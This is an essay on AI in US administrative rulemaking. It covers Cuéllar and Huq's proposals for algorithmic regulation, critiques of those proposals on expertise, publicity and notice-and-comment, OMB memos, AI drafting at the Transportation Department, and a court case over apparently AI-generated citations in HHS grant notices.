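On the usual account, Congress may give power to agencies because they can develop expertise and respond flexibly to a complicated world. Courts have traditionally deferred to agencies for much the same reasons. Calo and Citron argue that agencies give up that expertise and flexibility when they automate, and with them the justification for having agencies at all.

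One of Cuéllar and Huq's main examples is Arkansas, where nurses used to visit disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and decide how much home care they needed. In 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm, which cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted that they didn't know how the algorithm worked. When its designer checked one woman's case by hand in court, he found a mistake that the agency had missed. The algorithm also illustrates the inattentive design that worries them, since its errors affected disabled people and seem to have been unintended.

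Coglianese and Lehr had argued that an algorithm's precise goal satisfies the constitutional test for delegation. Calo and Citron doubt that. They also think passing the test would mean little if the agency no longer used its expertise and judgment, because those are the reason the test exists. Congress could then hire the software company directly, they suggest.

Calo and Citron intend this as a warning, but Cuéllar and Huq propose something close to it when they suggest that legislators put their own judgments into the tool. Cuéllar and Huq answer that human judgment remains at the design stage. They could add that AIR is meant to supply the flexibility these older systems lacked. In Arkansas, for example, the algorithm placed each person in a category, where she had to stay even if her needs changed. Calo and Citron accept that officials could become experts in their systems and that the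 systems could respond to new conditions in real time, but two decades of evidence make them skeptical.

The case for AIR is therefore reasonable on flexibility but weaker on expertise. Officials who couldn't explain a fixed formula would have even more trouble explaining one that changed every week. It is unclear how common this problem is, because Calo and Citron's examples come from lawsuits, which tend to expose the worst systems, and mostly from states. Coglianese raises a different concern, that even a well-run automated state might be less empathic. For example, a nurse visiting someone at home can notice things that the designers of a form didn't anticipate.

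### Can a rule that keeps changing be law?

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, makes an objection that would apply even if the officials were experts and the algorithm were accurate. Drawing on legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, Kolt holds that law must be general and public. Roughly, it must apply to whole classes of people and cases, and people must be able to find out what it requires. In Kolt's view, rules that adapt in real time would be neither, so they would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law. Kolt also worries that new rules might arrive too fast for people to know what the current law is.

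Kolt is writing about rules made by AI agents, possibly ones far more capable than people, and cites Cuéllar and Huq only as an example of work on algorithms in government. But the objection fits AIR well. A factory might order equipment to meet an emissions target that changes before the equipment arrives.

Cuéllar and Huq could reply that a formula can be general and public even when its results keep changing. The same algorithm could govern every factory, and the agency could publish it. The quarterly telecommunications fee in *Consumers' Research* works this way. But anyone can check that formula with a calculator. A learned model with thousands of variables might in effect set a separate rule for each factory, and the owner would learn very little from its published parameters.

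Regulators could help by updating the model on a schedule and publishing each version before it took effect, though they would lose some speed. Greece's border-testing system updated its estimates daily, but travelers had little need to plan around them. Real-time adaptation seems easiest to defend when, as in Greece, the government is allocating its own resources, and hardest when it imposes duties that take people time and money to meet.

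### Comments on every update

Cuéllar and Huq don't consider whether each update would need its own notice and comment. Coglianese and Lehr thought that a rule letting an algorithm keep setting the standard would probably avoid this. One sensible approach would be to treat new estimates differently from new instructions. When the program in the invented example lowered its estimate of a warning sign's reliability, it was applying a formula on which the public could already have commented. A new weight for missed crimes would be a change of policy, and an agency should have to propose it openly. A court might still object to a new estimate if nobody could have foreseen its consequences during the comment period.

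The agency would at least have to be candid at the start. In Arkansas, a state judge ordered an agency to stop using its algorithm because it had not explained, when it made the rule, that an automated system would replace human decision-makers. The agency then tried to avoid the requirement with an "emergency" rule, but the judge blocked that too and found the agency in contempt. Turning a policy into code requires many small decisions, some of which change the policy. Calo and Citron also mention a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment.

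### Fixed editions and moving algorithms

A large model would not fit in the *Federal Register*, so an agency might want to incorporate it by reference. Section 51.1 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits incorporation to the approved edition of a publication, without later revisions. The rule must also give the publication's date and edition, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. To change the publication, an agency has to publish notice, under a provision that Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) reproduces. An agency could therefore incorporate a frozen version of a model and publish a notice whenever it retrained the model, but it could not incorporate future versions in advance.

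In 1979, the Office of the Federal Register complained that some agencies were enforcing later editions of incorporated material than the ones their rules named. It began approving material for one year at a time but stopped in 1982 because annual review was "neither practical nor efficient", according to its *Incorporation by Reference* (2014). If yearly checks on printed standards were too much work, weekly checks on learning algorithms would need a very different system. The office also presumes that an agency should not incorporate material it developed itself, except in limited circumstances, which could rule out many algorithms built in-house.

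Cuéllar and Huq note that some laws already allow for changing knowledge. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health". But officials issue each new standard under that law, so the public can see and challenge it. Writing the learning procedure into the text of the rule, as with the formula for the telecommunications fee, would be a closer fit. Because the text would stay the same while its results changed, this might satisfy the fixed-edition requirement, but it wouldn't help a company that couldn't work out the results.

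### How to test whether people can follow and challenge it

Agencies could test whether an updating rule can be public and open to challenge. They could publish dated versions of a tool and ask compliance staff, lawyers and ordinary claimants what it required in particular cases on particular days. If most of them answered correctly, Kolt's objection about publicity would be much weaker. Because a rule can be public without being contestable, agencies could also plant errors in a trial run and measure how many the affected people found and got corrected.

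Courts have already used a standard like this. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's algorithm and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. Calo and Citron report that a federal court found a due process violation because the teachers could not replicate and challenge their scores. The court also observed that one teacher's wrong score could alter every other teacher's. Learning rules could have a similar problem, because a mistaken decision in one person's case may become training data for the next version. An appeal that corrected only that person's case would then leave the error in the rule applied to everyone else.

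## How the authors would oversee such regulation, and what agencies have done

Cuéllar and Huq expect technical limits and public resistance to keep AIR narrow for some time. They are more interested in what they call metaregulation, the law that governs how agencies adopt, test and oversee AI tools. Government already checks ordinary rules, mainly through cost-benefit analysis, but Cuéllar and Huq think AIR needs new tools. They propose five, most of them in only a sentence or two.

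### The five proposals

A sandbox is a controlled setting where a government can build and test a tool before it has legal force. Cuéllar and Huq want sandboxes to come with transparency and benchmarking (measuring a tool's performance against a known standard). This could catch a badly specified reward, since a trial of the pollution standard might show, for example, that it was tightening limits only near the air monitors. A trial would be less useful against manipulation, because companies have little reason to game a standard that doesn't bind them yet. Cuéllar and Huq don't say who would choose the benchmark or how well a tool would have to perform.

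The second proposal is for people who can't read code. A rule that contains an algorithm might also contain a mechanism to "translate" its requirements into ordinary language. This leaves open which version is the law if the two conflict. Suppose the translation describes runs of cash deposits as a warning sign, but the algorithm has since learned to look for a different one. A bank that relied on the translation could miss the new sign and lose its safe harbor. Congress could make the translation binding until the agency issued a new one, but then the rule would adapt only as fast as the agency updated the translation.

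Cuéllar and Huq also suggest that the law might require periodic audits for "practical bias along race, gender, and other lines", with repeal of the rule as the penalty for failure. This is the most forceful of their five proposals, but they leave open how to measure bias, and someone would have to choose a measure. For example, suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly accuses 5% of honest claimants in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The first group has 100 fraudulent claimants, so the tool accuses 80 of them and 45 honest people. The second has only 20, so it accuses 16 of them and 49 honest people. An auditor who compared the share of honest people accused would find 5% in both groups and pass the tool. An auditor who compared the share of accusations that were wrong would find 36% in the first group and 75% in the second, and might well fail it.

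Repeal could also hurt the people the rule protects. If the pollution standard failed its audit and nothing replaced it, factories might have no limit, and some companies would be glad to see it fail. Auditors who knew this might hesitate to fail a rule. A statute could reduce the problem by naming a conventional rule to replace it, but the essay doesn't discuss what would apply after repeal.

Tripwires would work between audits. Cuéllar and Huq want them to guard against excessive coercion, private interests taking control of a tool, and violations of rights such as due process. They don't say what would trigger a tripwire or what would happen next. In Michigan, one might have suspended wage seizures once reviewers were reversing more than a fifth of the fraud findings they checked. A numerical threshold would be harder to set for private control. Whoever could suspend a tool or switch it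 back on would also regain some of the discretion that AIR was supposed to remove.

Cuéllar and Huq's last proposal is a federal agency that would find, test and audit digital tools and hear the public's complaints about them. They model it on the General Services Administration (GSA), established by President Truman in 1949, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. They hope the agency could help with the government's persistent trouble in buying technology, and could attract experts through rotations and part-time posts, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. It would address the ignorance that officials in Arkansas admitted to. But an agency that both chose and audited tools would be judging its own purchases, and the essay doesn't say who would audit the agency. The president can also remove the GSA's head at will, so the head of a similar agency would answer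 to the president whose policies the agency was checking.

### What exists in federal practice

Parts of this system now exist, mostly under memos from OMB, the White House budget office. The main one, M-25-21 (April 2025), pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a paper for the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that it puts speed first. The memo also sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. Before deploying such a tool, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects, and have someone who didn't develop the tool review the assessment. Afterwards the agency must monitor the tool, have people oversee it, and give those it affects a way to appeal. If a tool doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

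A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, is meant to keep agencies from depending on a single vendor and directs the GSA to collect shared purchasing resources online. In August 2025 the GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare commercial models.

The government has a central buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA), and something like a sandbox. The duty to stop using a noncompliant tool resembles a tripwire, but each agency decides whether its own tool complies. The GSA mostly handles purchasing and shared technology; it doesn't audit other agencies or hear complaints. M-25-21 doesn't require a plain-language translation or a separate bias audit, although under the 2024 memo it replaced, agencies had to look for and reduce discrimination. OMB can also rewrite its memos without asking Congress.

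The administration's July 2025 executive order on bias, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", addresses "ideological biases" in AI models, whereas Cuéllar and Huq worry most about material harm to historically subordinated groups. A tool could pass an audit under one definition of bias and fail under the other.

The high-impact category probably leaves out most AI drafting too, because an agency can say that the official who signs a regulation made the decision.

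### Drafting and cutting regulations with AI

In December 2025, more than 100 Department of Transportation employees watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini, a language model, could write regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica described the plan to use Gemini this way, based on department records, meeting notes and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. According to one attendee, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule and staff could do the rest.

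The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later set a target of 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. According to the meeting notes, Zerzan said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and "We want good enough." An employee told ProPublica that by then the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

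Several alarmed employees said that writing a transportation rule takes knowledge of the subject and of the related statutes, regulations and court decisions, and that a mistake could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One thought staff would be left to "proofread this machine product". Models have improved since then, so doubts about the quality of Gemini's drafts may be out of date. The worry about checking them probably still applies, because the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, and a 30-day schedule leaves those who remain little time to disagree with a draft.

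In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a more sweeping plan, a leaked presentation in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The software would draft the necessary documents and attorneys would edit them. The plan went far beyond the Administrative Conference's 2023 recommendation that agencies use algorithms to find problems such as redundant rules and wrong cross-references.

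According to Skerry, DOGE associates at the housing department built a tool called SweetREX to find parts of regulations that no statute requires and to speed up their revision. They planned to offer it to other agencies. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued four agencies in October 2025 for records about SweetREX and other uses of AI in deregulation, and the case was still unresolved in May 2026. Another group sued the Education Department that October to learn whether it had used AI to review and answer public comments.

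### Why an AI-drafted rule mostly isn't AIR

Drafting is part of what Cuéllar and Huq call rule formulation, one of their four points of entry for AI. But a regulation that Gemini drafts can't drift, because it will require the same thing in five years unless somebody amends it. SweetREX is a harder case because deciding whether a statute requires a regulation is legal interpretation. An agency that nearly always accepted the tool's answer might be "relying heavily" on an algorithm to interpret the law.

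The concern about hidden human judgment does apply to AI drafting. In AIR, people make the important choices when they design the tool. When agency staff draft with AI, they make some of those choices when they write the prompt and others when they leave a sentence alone because it reads well. A model-generated draft might include an exemption for small firms that nobody at the agency had considered, and that exemption could become law because no one objected.

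An official still signs the rule, but Cuéllar and Huq want that official to take responsibility by considering what the rule does to people, which is difficult for someone who hasn't thought through the reasons for it. The Gemini presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of regulations "word salad". Agencies use preambles to explain their choices and answer comments, and courts rely heavily on them when reviewing rules.

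Drafting rules with a language model lacks most of AIR's advantages. The model can draft a rule without anyone stating how much a missed violation matters compared with a false alarm, so the trade-offs stay as vague as before. Agency costs may even rise, because fast drafting helps whoever is in office rewrite or repeal what earlier officials did, whereas AIR was meant to hold later officials to what the legislature enacted. Fast drafting does offer some of AIR's flexibility, since agencies can also update rules quickly, and the public would still get to comment on each change.

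### Suspicious citations in court

By the summer of 2026, former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn agency actions taken with the help of AI, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The issue soon arose in a lawsuit over grants rather than a regulation. The Department of Health and Human Services had changed the terms of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to require every program to teach "body literacy", and two counties and two health and education groups sued. In August, the court partly granted their request to block the policy while the case continues (Cooper, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

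Judge Cooper wrote that the grant notices cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the department's claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that, of seven cited articles, two appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals named. The headline goes further than the judge's words, which express only a suspicion that the department used AI. In the excerpts that Public Citizen published, the judge also cites unexplained grant criteria in concluding that the policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious". Those criteria would have given the court a reason to block the policy even if the department hadn't used AI.

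The case is still encouraging for oversight. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs found the errors by looking up each citation, without needing the department to admit anything. But a false citation is unusually easy to check. If a model had chosen real studies selectively, or supplied a plausible reason that no official had considered, a library search might not have revealed it.

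### Challenging what nobody discloses

Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks this lack of information is the main legal problem. People can't challenge a rule over an agency's misuse of AI unless they know the agency used it. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and readers can't reliably recognize AI-written text, so would-be challengers don't know which rules to contest, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

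Courts add to the difficulty by applying the presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials have done their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise. The public has never known which employees wrote a given rule, or whether an industry supplied some of the wording. Dooling thinks this secrecy might have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled their own drafting. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking but regards policy decisions as "human terrain".

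An agency is supposed to make a reasoned decision, not just publish one. A court that judges a rule only by its reasons, whoever wrote them, can reject bad reasons but can't tell whether the agency actually considered good ones. Skerry cites an argument by Governing for Impact, another advocacy group, that existing law may already require some disclosure. Agencies have to explain the mathematical models behind their rules, so they might also have to explain how they prompted an AI tool and checked its answers.

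Disclosing only that an agency used AI would soon be useless, because that would be true of nearly every rule. It would be more useful to disclose which choices a model proposed and which person approved each one. The federal inventory doesn't include this information.

### Better government or better-looking reasons?

Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. He describes bureaucracy as a system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and expects AI to improve all four and make government easier for outsiders to examine. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that AI will improve what agencies can do without changing what their officials want. The reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones it acted on, so a more capable agency might just produce better-looking justifications.

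Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, applies the same reasoning to public comments. A detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Agencies may then discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write them. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

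Broughel may underrate the present system when he calls the visible process largely a formality. He also reports a federal survey of 52 program offices, almost all of which said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. The offices were describing their own work, but their answers suggest that the present process has value that could be lost.

His objection also applies less to AIR than to AI-drafted rules, because a preamble can give reasons that had no effect on the decision, while a cost function does affect the results, as long as the agency publishes the version it runs. Officials could still hide why they chose the function's numbers. An agency could also run benchmarks and bias audits just for show, by choosing tests it knew its tool would pass.

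In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions directly. The disagreement is over whether anyone will build and use that kind of oversight. So far the federal record favors Broughel, since agencies adopted drafting tools quickly while outside groups have had to sue for basic information about them. The grant case gives Caputo some support, because a court acted on errors that outsiders had found.

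Researchers could settle much of this if agencies disclosed what AI did in each rulemaking. They could compare AI-assisted rules with similar ones that people drafted alone, counting how often courts struck the rules down, how often comments changed them, and how many factual errors outsiders found. They could also count the tools that agencies stopped using after a failed test and the waivers that kept other tools in use. Caputo's optimism would look justified if agencies withdrew bad tools and comments kept changing rules, but Broughel would be right if preambles grew longer and more polished while agencies waived their own requirements and ignored comments.
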